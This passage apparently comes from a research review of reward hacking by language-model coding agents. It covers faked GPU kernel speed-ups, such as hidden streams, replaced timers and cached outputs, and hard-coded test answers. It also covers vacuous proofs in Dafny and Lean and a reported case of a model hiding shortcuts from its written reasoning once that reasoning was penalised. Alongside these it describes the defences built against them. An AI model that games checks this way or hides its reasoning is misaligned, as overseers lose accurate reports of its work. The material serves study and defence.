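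A harness discards a kernel if an overflow crashes it or makes it slow, but gives it a top score if the overflow makes it seem 100 times faster. A search like Sakana's then includes that kernel in later prompts as the best example so far. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* reports that once an agent had exploited a loophole, its later attempts tended to inherit the exploit. Selection can therefore make an accidental exploit recur without any intent, as it did with GenProg's deletions.

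It seems reasonable to call Sakana's case reward hacking, since the search repeatedly rewarded speed and kept what scored well. Wafer's account describes a single kernel and doesn't show that selection produced it, so "degenerate solution" is the safer term, because it describes the result without implying anything about the model's motives. Similarly, the softmax kernel that wrote 0.3% of its output came from ordinary sampling with no optimisation pressure, though the paper warns that using the benchmark as a training reward would encourage such exploits.

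If people call every false speed-up cheating, they may try to change the model when the fault is in the harness. In a later investigation of misleading timings, Arellano ran 27 experiments and traced the problem to Wafer's own benchmark code, which took three lines to fix.

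## How often language-model coding agents exploit their tests, and which checks catch them

The Sakana and Wafer incidents showed that language models can write kernels that pass tests without doing the required computation, but not how often this happens. Several groups have since measured the rate, with results from under 1% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count. Outright tampering with a test or timer is fairly rare in most of these studies, but programs that lose their good scores on harder tests are common, and many of those are genuine attempts to solve the task.

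### Rejected submissions at NVIDIA

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark of 235 kernel problems that NVIDIA drew from 124 AI models. To get fast solutions for comparison, they let groups of agents work on each problem over several rounds, and later groups could start from any valid kernel found so far. Run-time checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%. Four types account for most of them:

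| Exploit | Where the false speed-up comes from | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered precision | The kernel calculates in a less precise number format than the task asks for, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | The program replaces the code that measures its running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden parallel work | The kernel runs in a GPU queue, or stream, that the timer does not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
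| Cached outputs | The program stores its answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The largest category, reduced precision, is also the least clear-cut. A kernel has no legitimate reason to replace the timer, but some problems don't need 32 bits of precision. Lin and colleagues allow a lower-precision format inside the kernel if the input and output types match and the result stays within a tight tolerance.

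One rejected kernel used a feature that records GPU operations and replays them later. The recording pass computed the right answer, but the kernel had run in a different stream, so the recording was empty. Every timed replay therefore did nothing and finished almost instantly. Like the overflow in Wafer's kernel, this could have been an honest mistake.

The 14.5% covers only what the checks caught. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many exploits the checks missed or how many legitimate kernels they rejected, but they saw submissions that carried precompiled machine code as encoded text, which reviewers can't read.

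### What training for speed reinforces

NVIDIA's agents could pass on an exploit only through the kernels that later agents saw. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making highly rewarded outputs more likely. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model on the 250 KernelBench tasks, with speed as the reward. In the first version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) opened extra streams that the timer ignored. This produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up, although the computation was no faster.

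Li and colleagues concluded that prompt instructions could not solve this, so they made the timer wait for every stream. With this and their other fixes, the average speed-up was 3.12 and the median 1.42.

Other programs from the training runs exploited different loopholes. Some reduced the problem's dimensions so there was less to compute. Others cached answers by the input's memory address and returned an old answer when a new input occupied the same address. The old answer was wrong, but in a few cases it was close enough to fall within the tolerance. GitHub users found another trick, in which the program returned an object that did its calculation only when the harness compared it with the right answer, after timing had ended.

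Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, offer an explanation of when such habits take hold. They first trained a small model with 7 billion parameters, which often copied the PyTorch reference or called it instead of writing a kernel. They think this happens when the tasks are too hard for the model, and their training method shows why. In its simplest form, it samples 16 answers to a task and compares each with the group:

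advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

The training step strengthens answers in proportion to their advantage. If eight of the 16 answers earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each successful answer has an advantage of 1. If only one answer earns a reward, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small the reward is. When a model can't write a working kernel, that one answer is likely to be a copy of the reference, so training strengthens copying almost four times as much as it would strengthen a successful answer on a task the model solves half the time.

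Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. It still took a shortcut, though a milder one: it wrote its own code for the easy steps of a task and left the compute-heavy step, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. They don't report how often either model cheated, so the only evidence for a link between difficulty and cheating is their observations and the arithmetic above.

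Strong models are not immune. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, identified six kinds of false kernel:

- The program calls the library's own operation and contains no custom kernel.
- It calls the library, then passes the result through a kernel that only copies it.
- Its kernels add zero or multiply by one.
- It runs a real kernel and ignores the result.
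- It puts the kernel in a branch that never executes.
- It defines a kernel and never calls it.

All six can return exactly the right numbers, so even the strictest output comparison would not reject them. The task was to write a kernel, but the output check covers only the answer, not how the program produced it. The reward formula encourages this, since a correct program that only matches the speed of PyTorch's compiler earns slightly more than half the maximum.

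### Scores that do not carry over

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, reprinted in their *SpecBench* (2026), compares the score that an agent optimises with one it never sees. Agents based on three models spent 100 steps speeding up each of 43 kernels. They saw only the speed of the kernel by itself, while the hidden score was the training speed of a complete AI model using the new kernel. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster by itself but training was not, or the training test failed. On ten algorithm problems, where the agents saw only some of the test cases, the corresponding figure was 46.8%.

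The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, but that definition is too broad for the figures to show how often agents cheat. A kernel can be faster and still make no difference to training if training spends little time in it. The trend is more informative. The gap between success on the visible and hidden measures widened from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100, so the later steps mostly produced improvements that appeared only on the benchmark.

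More optimisation doesn't always have this effect. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own working code, with versions kept or discarded based on a numeric grade. Later agents exploited the benchmark less often than earlier ones on 38 combinations of kernel and training context that weren't used for selection. The experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the improvement.

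SpecBench itself tests larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. For each of its 30 tasks, the visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine features that the written specification already requires. Zhao and colleagues measure

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to increase with program size. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, though, and weaker models had larger gaps.

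In the most extreme case, the search selected a lookup table in place of a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through the existing GCC compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that returned the stored output for each input. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

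Deliberate exploits like this were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues classified. More often, an agent had built features separately that did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had created. This is closer to overfitting than to cheating, since the program does much of the task but fails on cases the visible tests don't cover.

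The C compiler written by Claude, which Regehr had tested with random programs, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. People had supervised its development against a large GCC test suite, but that suite checked only valid programs. Almost all the compiler's failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. It seems a stretch to call this reward hacking, as Zhao and colleagues do, but it is a good example of an incomplete specification.

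### Hard-coded answers

*EvilGenie* measures more direct forms of cheating. It gives an agent 154 hard problems from programming contests, one at a time, in a folder that also contains the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can read and edit everything, so it can easily copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests. The results for the 145 problems with clear specifications were:

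| Agent | Hard-coded answers | Changed the tests before passing | Partial method that suits the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

A typical partial method solves small inputs by trying every possibility and prints 0 for all larger ones, because 0 is often the right answer. The benchmark doesn't count this as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort. In the one case of a changed test script, Gemini edited the script because of an apparent input problem and removed the time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script.

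On the other nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so an honest solution could fail. One problem had a huge number of correct answers for one input, but the test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference from the clear problems is large.

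Comparisons with other benchmarks show that a model's cheating rate on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another. ImpossibleBench alters tests so that no program that follows the specification can pass, and on its contest problems GPT-5 cheated around 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 around 5%. *EvilGenie* suggests that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another.

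### Rules and a protected harness

The simplest defences block a known exploit directly. Making the timer wait for all streams closes the loophole that Li and colleagues found and does not penalise legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues instead banned extra streams altogether. This also stops legitimate kernels from running independent steps in parallel, though the researchers expect that to matter little for large language model workloads.

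NVIDIA's harness also runs each submission in a separate process and then checks whether the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. It gives every timed run a fresh copy of the inputs at a new address, so a program can't use the address to find a stored answer. Each safeguard has a clear purpose, but Lin and colleagues don't measure how much each one contributes.

They also calculate the shortest time the hardware could take, and they inspect any kernel that beats it rather than rejecting it automatically. The calculation uses the inputs' sizes but not their values, so a kernel can legitimately beat this limit if the data are repetitive or the answer is constant.

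Checking a program's code can catch fake kernels that return correct numbers. Tehrani and colleagues start at the program's entry point, follow every name it refers to, and require at least one custom kernel among them. This catches programs that have no custom kernel, or that define one and never refer to it again. By their description, it would miss a kernel in a branch that never executes, because the branch still mentions the kernel's name. It would also miss kernels that only copy data or add zero, so they rely on a second check for those, with GPT-5 as the judge.

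*CANN BENCH* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, applies a similar rule at run time. A correct program gets credit for speed only if the harness can attribute the run to the candidate's own kernel. This addresses the problem more directly than reading the code, but a person still has to examine submissions that contain precompiled programs.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are very effective at catching memorised answers, as the table presented as a compiler shows. They are less reliable at telling cheating from ordinary mistakes. In *EvilGenie*, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking, three were partial methods, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial methods, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests as well, because both sets of tests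 came from the same poor selection of cases.

Checking only programs that pass the visible tests would miss some attempts to exploit those tests. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded solutions to clear problems failed the visible tests because the agent had copied only a few of the answers.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, as the hidden tests do. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Extra tests probably help when the agent can do work that the original visible tests didn't require, and do little when it can't.

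CANN Bench has 20 public and 80 hidden cases for each operation. The hidden cases keep a kernel tuned only to the public ones from passing. A program that calls the library instead of running its own kernel would still pass all 100, so the benchmark also needs its rule about whose kernel ran.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, put each generated kernel back into the AI framework it came from, then measure whether models running on it are still accurate and how fast the whole system is. They argue that a trick that affects only a kernel's own benchmark can't speed up the whole system. Their argument fits the earlier study, in which most kernel speed-ups disappeared in full training runs. The tests take a lot of work to build. After a keyword search, about 2,000 code changes still needed manual review, and only 31 became tasks. The models completed 18.7% of the tasks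 on average.

### Another model as judge

On *EvilGenie*'s clear problems, language models that read the submitted code detected cheating more accurately than hidden tests did. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating. The older GPT-4.1 made no errors. The comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers did not check every solution that all the detectors had accepted. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two honest solutions and missed two that cheated. It classified the hard-coded answers in the two it missed as honest mistakes because it did not have access to the faulty tests they were meant to satisfy.

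Contest programs are easy to judge because they are short, but Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a collection of 517 recorded runs covering 54 kinds of exploit, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits. A judge also costs more to run than a hidden test. Li and colleagues limit the cost during training by calling their judge only after a sudden jump in reward, and they show it the three most similar exploits from a growing database.

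An agent can also judge its own work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tried pausing the search so that the model could look through its history for signs of exploitation. These are the shares of runs that improved only the visible score:

| When the model reviewed its history | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
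| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

At least some of these differences are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not. The last row is harder to dismiss as noise, but its two results conflict. The reviews changed neither the score nor the tests, and the search continued to favour whatever scored best.

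### Attack and repair

All these defences depend on somebody thinking of the exploit first. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use other agents to find exploits. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, without showing them the code that checked the results. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). Because they were told to cheat, this figure measures how many tasks have a loophole.

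The repair method repeats three steps:

1. An attacking agent tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a repairing agent changes the check to block the exploit.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new check rejects its solution, the change is undone.

The attacker is allowed to read the checking code, unlike the models that will later be tested with it. On one KernelBench task, reading the code led the attacker to an exploit that slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, for an apparent speed-up of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts. Repairs can also carry over between tasks that share a harness.

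Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the repairs, then tested them with stronger ones:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, model's own attacks succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, model's own attacks succeed (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts pass (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% |
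| Terminal-Bench, published exploits succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, model's own attacks succeed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts pass (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench zeros do not rule out smaller false speed-ups, because an attack counted as successful only if it produced an apparent speed-up of at least 12 times. A kernel with a false speed-up of five times would count as blocked. The repaired check also initially rejected every legitimate solution.

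That happened because Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver on KernelBench with the fixed reference program to save time. The reference never uses PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the third step revealed no problem when a repair disabled that function. They later showed the repairing agent some honest solutions that had failed, and it relaxed two of the restrictions. One had required each trial to run in isolation, which broke solutions that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's maths library. Acceptance returned to 98%, and the attacks still failed.

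On the 77 varied Terminal-Bench tasks in this experiment, a model acted as the solver throughout. The checks still became too strict, and honest attempts passed 11 percentage points less often. For one debugging task, the repairing agent added a test that blocked false claims of success but also rejected sound solutions that had changed the function being optimised.

Some tasks have no adequate check. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different environment.

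### Penalising the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a shortcut is often easier to spot there than in the code. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning during one training run.

Google reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61% under the penalty, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A check of the reasoning alone would therefore have made the penalty look successful. The penalty was itself an imperfect check, because the model could satisfy it by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write there. Monitoring the reasoning is useful only as long as training doesn't encourage the model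 to leave things out of it.

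## Code with machine-checked proofs: specifications that say too little

A proof can cover every input, whereas tests check only some and a model that judges code can overlook an exploit. In verified code generation, a language model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. Common checkers are Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, which verifies Rust code; and Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to a solver and need only hints, such as loop invariants. In Lean, the author supplies the proof, and a small core program checks every step.

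An accepted proof rules out many of the tricks described so far. A program that only looks up stored test answers fails because the proof has to cover inputs that are not in the table. Dafny also accepts a program only after proving that every array access is in bounds and no divisor is zero. Dafny doesn't run the program while verifying it, so the program can't tamper with the check.

The proof shows only that Pre(x) → Post(x, p(x)) holds for every x. If Pre or Post is wrong, a useless program can have a valid proof.

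### Passing the checker without doing the task

This Dafny method should return the larger of two numbers. The keyword `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition.

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires a < b && b < a
  ensures m >= a && m >= b && (m == a || m == b)
{ m := 0; }
```

No two numbers satisfy the precondition, so `Max` can return 0 and still verify. A call from another verified method would expose the fault, because Dafny requires a proof of the precondition at every call, but a benchmark that checks `Max` alone contains no such call.

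The postcondition can be trivial instead:

```
  ensures m >= a || m < a
```

Every number m satisfies this. Real cases are harder to spot. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FVAPPS, a set of Lean tasks whose specifications a language model wrote. The task is to find the lowest cost of winning every vote, when each voter either takes a bribe or votes for free once enough others do. The specification requires the cost to be at least zero, at most the sum of all the bribes, zero if no voter needs others to vote first, and zero in one small example. A program that always returns 0 meets all four requirements.

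A model can also add an assumption to the proof:

```
{ m := 0; assume false; }
```

Dafny accepts an `assume` statement without proof, and if that statement is false, anything can be proved from it. Programmers use `assume` to debug unfinished proofs. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `axiom` adds an unproved statement. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an agent based on the model Kimi K2.5 that sometimes added a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote a fixed specification. Some failed attempts therefore counted as successes until the researchers made their harness restore the original text.

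An endless loop meets any specification that covers only what happens when the program returns:

```
  decreases *
{ while true decreases * { } }
```

Dafny normally requires proof that a loop ends. The clause `decreases *` switches that requirement off.

### When division by zero has a value

In Lean's logic, division has to return something for every pair of numbers, including when the divisor is zero. Lean sets n / 0 to 0. Solvers that reason about fixed-width binary numbers, called bit-vectors, follow a standard in which unsigned division by zero gives all ones, which is 255 for eight bits. These conventions introduce no contradictions, and they save authors from having to prove that a divisor is nonzero at every step. But a specification can accidentally depend on them. (Souper avoids this by telling its solver that the divisor is never zero.)

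Suppose a function takes a number of parcels n and a limit m, and should return enough drivers that nobody carries more than m parcels. The author writes the requirement as n / drivers ≤ m. This Lean program meets it:

```
def drivers (n m : Nat) : Nat := 0

theorem load_ok (n m : Nat) : n / drivers n m ≤ m := by
  simp [drivers]
```

The proof takes three steps:

1. The function returns 0, so the left side is n / 0.
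2. By Lean's convention, n / 0 is 0.
3. Zero is less than or equal to every natural number m.

If the search also minimised the number of drivers, it would always return zero drivers. In a solver with eight-bit numbers, zero drivers would instead give a computed load of 255 parcels per driver, which fails any limit below 255. Zero drivers would then satisfy the opposite requirement, that each driver carries at least m parcels, because m cannot exceed 255.

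Requiring at least one driver rules out the trivial answer but leaves a second fault. Lean rounds 10 / 3 down to 3, so the specification accepts three drivers for n = 10 parcels and a limit of m = 3 parcels each, although one driver would have to carry four. The condition n ≤ m × drivers is better because it avoids division. It needs the precondition m > 0, since no number of drivers is enough if the limit is zero.

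Similar conventions caused errors in the Lean benchmark that Sosso and colleagues audited. Four specifications were wrong because subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 or division rounds down, and four more were wrong because reading past the end of a list returns a default value.

### Searching for the termination argument too

Srivastava, Gulwani and Foster addressed endless loops in 2010, in *From Program Verification to Program Synthesis*. Their method has a solver look for the program, its loop invariants and its termination argument together. One group of conditions ensures that the result is right if the program ends. Another requires the branches to cover every case, so that a program can't pass by having no branch to take. The third requires progress. For a loop with invariant I and condition G, the solver has to find a whole-number quantity r such that

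I(s) ∧ G(s) → r(s) ≥ 0 ∧ r(s′) < r(s)

where s is the program's state before a pass through the loop and s′ is the state after it. If a loop counts i up to n, then r can be n − i. The loop `while true { }` has no such r, because its state never changes.

This closes the loophole completely, but some useful programs have no known proof that they terminate. One task that Sosso and colleagues examined follows the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number k with 3k + 1. Proving any solution correct essentially requires proving the Collatz conjecture, which says the sequence always reaches 1.

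A different remedy applies when a tool has to infer the specification of existing code. The precondition "false" and the postcondition "true" are valid for every program, so validity alone is a poor goal. The tool should prefer the weakest precondition, which allows the most inputs, and the strongest postcondition, which excludes the most outputs. For a program that divides by d, the preconditions d = 1 and d > 0 both prevent division by zero, but d ≠ 0 is the weakest precondition that does.

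The strongest postcondition is riskier because it describes whatever the code does, including its bugs. If a buggy `Max` always returns `a`, its strongest postcondition is `m = a`. Language models make a similar mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined generated specifications that had accepted incorrect code. For all three models tested, more than half of these specifications followed the faulty code instead of the written requirement (82% for GPT-5.5), while the rest were only too weak.

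### What happens without a filter

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) ran into several of these loopholes in succession. Their system had a Llama model translate Dafny programs into Verus, and used the verified translations as examples in later rounds. When they removed the filters in a trial on 100 programs, the model wrote `assume(false)` in one translation. That translation passed verification and became an example, and the model soon used the statement in every program. Once they blocked it, the model turned to trivial specifications and to a rarely used debugging feature that allows infinite loops.

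The full system has three filters. A text search rejects `assume(false)` and similar features. A language model compares each translated specification with the original. Another model makes 32 attempts to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any attempt passes verification, the system discards the translation. This third filter is the most useful against new tricks because it doesn't need a list of forbidden phrases. The final collection contains 247 translated programs and 579 successful exploits.

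Reinforcement learning creates the same pressure. In *Re:Form* (2025), rewarding the model for specifications that verified led it to write weak ones. According to *SpecRL* (2026), this happens because a trivial specification that verifies can earn more than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* gives no reward to candidates that contain `assume`, change the program, or use `ensures true` or `requires false`. A ban on those phrases would still miss `m >= a || m < a`, which is always true, so it helps that *SpecRL* also scores specifications with tests.

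### Comparison with a hidden reference

Thakur and colleagues designed a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks to prevent trivial specifications. The model writes a specification from an English description, then has to prove it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing. It also has to prove its program correct against the reference, so weakening its own specification does not help. People wrote the references, spending an average of 25 minutes on each and another 15 on review. The best systems in 2025 completed one task, adding two integers.

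Sosso and colleagues later tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same benchmark. The best agent completed 59 tasks, though the agents had at least an hour per attempt, compared with ten minutes for the original systems. The audit also found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80 tasks, the author had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. The most common error, in 15 tasks, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". If P is "the list is not empty", then "if P then Q" requires nothing for an empty list, but "P and Q" requires the empty list to be non-empty, which no program can achieve. In another 12, missing parentheses changed the meaning, sometimes making a condition on each element vacuous.

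Proof attempts exposed only about half of the flawed references. Claude proved a program correct against 13 of the 17 references whose flaw made them weaker, but against 21 of the other 64 flawed tasks. These figures include one task with a faulty helper function. A weaker specification is easier to satisfy, so the errors most likely to admit a degenerate program are also the least likely to make a proof fail.

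The equivalence check has a vacuous case of its own. For specifications P and Q, the theorem is

∀f: (∀x: P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x: Q(f, x))

If no program can satisfy either specification, P or Q, on all inputs, then both sides of a theorem stating their equivalence are always false, and the theorem holds even if P and Q differ. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

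Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, compare specifications in two directions instead. Let Post be the reference postcondition and Post* the generated one. Then Post* is

- sound if Pre(x) ∧ Post*(x, y) → Post(x, y), so that it accepts no wrong output
- complete if Pre(x) ∧ Post(x, y) → Post*(x, y), so that it rejects no right output

A postcondition that is always true is complete but not sound, so this method can distinguish a trivial specification from one that is too strict. The evaluator tries to prove soundness and completeness separately, and uses tests for either one it can't prove. A typical task has five correct cases and 12 incorrect ones, which the researchers made by altering correct cases. In one task, removing the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. A specification that doesn't fix the length of the result might also accept the incorrect case [1,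 2, 4]. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 52.3% of its specifications both sound and complete.

### Changing the program to test the specification

Incorrect cases also reveal faults in specifications written by newer models. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which the numbers in each pair must have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex checked only that they were not both even, so its specification accepted 3 and 6. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) adds test statements that the verifier should reject, and returns an error to the model if the verifier accepts one. Claude Opus 4.5 used this feedback to correct all four programs in the study whose preconditions were too weak or postconditions too strong.

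These methods require somebody to know which outputs are wrong. Mutation testing does not need that knowledge. It makes small changes to a verified program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs. A manual check of some of the changed programs that still verified found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines.

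If a changed program still verifies, the specification isn't necessarily weak, because the change may not affect the result. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore looks for a changed program that verifies and a permitted input for which its output differs from the original's. Even then, the specification may allow both outputs on purpose. For example, a specification for finding the position of some 7 in a list should accept any of the positions if there are several. Only the person who wrote the specification can say whether that freedom was intended.

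### How much "verified" tells the user

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, re-ran a published method that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, the results on three sets of programming tasks were:

| Tasks | Programs Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification |
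|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The last column understates the number of meaningful specifications, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` is informative but uses no separate definition. The middle column is stronger evidence of weak specifications, because a method without a postcondition guarantees nothing about its result. The example prompt may be the cause. It contains no postcondition, only expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs.

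With postconditions missing, the acceptance rate measured little more than freedom from run-time errors and endless loops. The omissions don't show that the model was avoiding the work, because the programs themselves were mostly good, and 92.6% of the HumanEval ones passed that benchmark's basic tests.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though errors in translation or in the test harness could explain some of these failures. One set, *VeriContest* (2026), also checks the specifications. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests on that set, only 535 (41%) also passed the specification checks.

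Preventing the model from writing or changing the specification removes part of the problem. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications and asked models for only the program and proof. Their harness rejects `assume(false)`, `sorry` and any change to the postcondition. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the nine models tested, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In a manually checked sample of the successes, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. A model could legitimately give a trivial solution to a weak specification.

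### Is a specification easier to review than code?

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls validating specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. On this view, a proof means that the specification has to be checked instead of the code. Bursuc and colleagues are more optimistic and imagine a future in which people write only specifications.

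The argument for optimism is that people can read a specification instead of the longer program. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the median specification has four lines and the median program nine. The advantage grows when a program becomes more complicated but its purpose stays the same. A specification for sorting needs the same two clauses whether the program is a simple loop or a heavily tuned parallel routine, so a reviewer who has checked the clauses once doesn't have to read the new code.

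But short specifications can still be hard to get right. Half the reference specifications that Thakur and colleagues wrote and reviewed by hand turned out to be flawed. Many of these errors concerned Lean's rules rather than the task, so automatic checks could catch a good share of them before a person reads the specification. Showing the reviewer a wrong program that passes, which the exploit search in AlphaVerus can produce, would probably also help, since "this accepts zero drivers" is much easier to judge than a formula.

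How much it helps to review a specification also depends on the task. The longest specification collected by Ye and colleagues has 62 lines, while their longest program has 38. Thakur and colleagues left out a task on the MD5 checksum, a fixed recipe for turning data into a short code, partly because its specification would have to describe the exact computation. Reviewing that specification would in effect mean reviewing the program.
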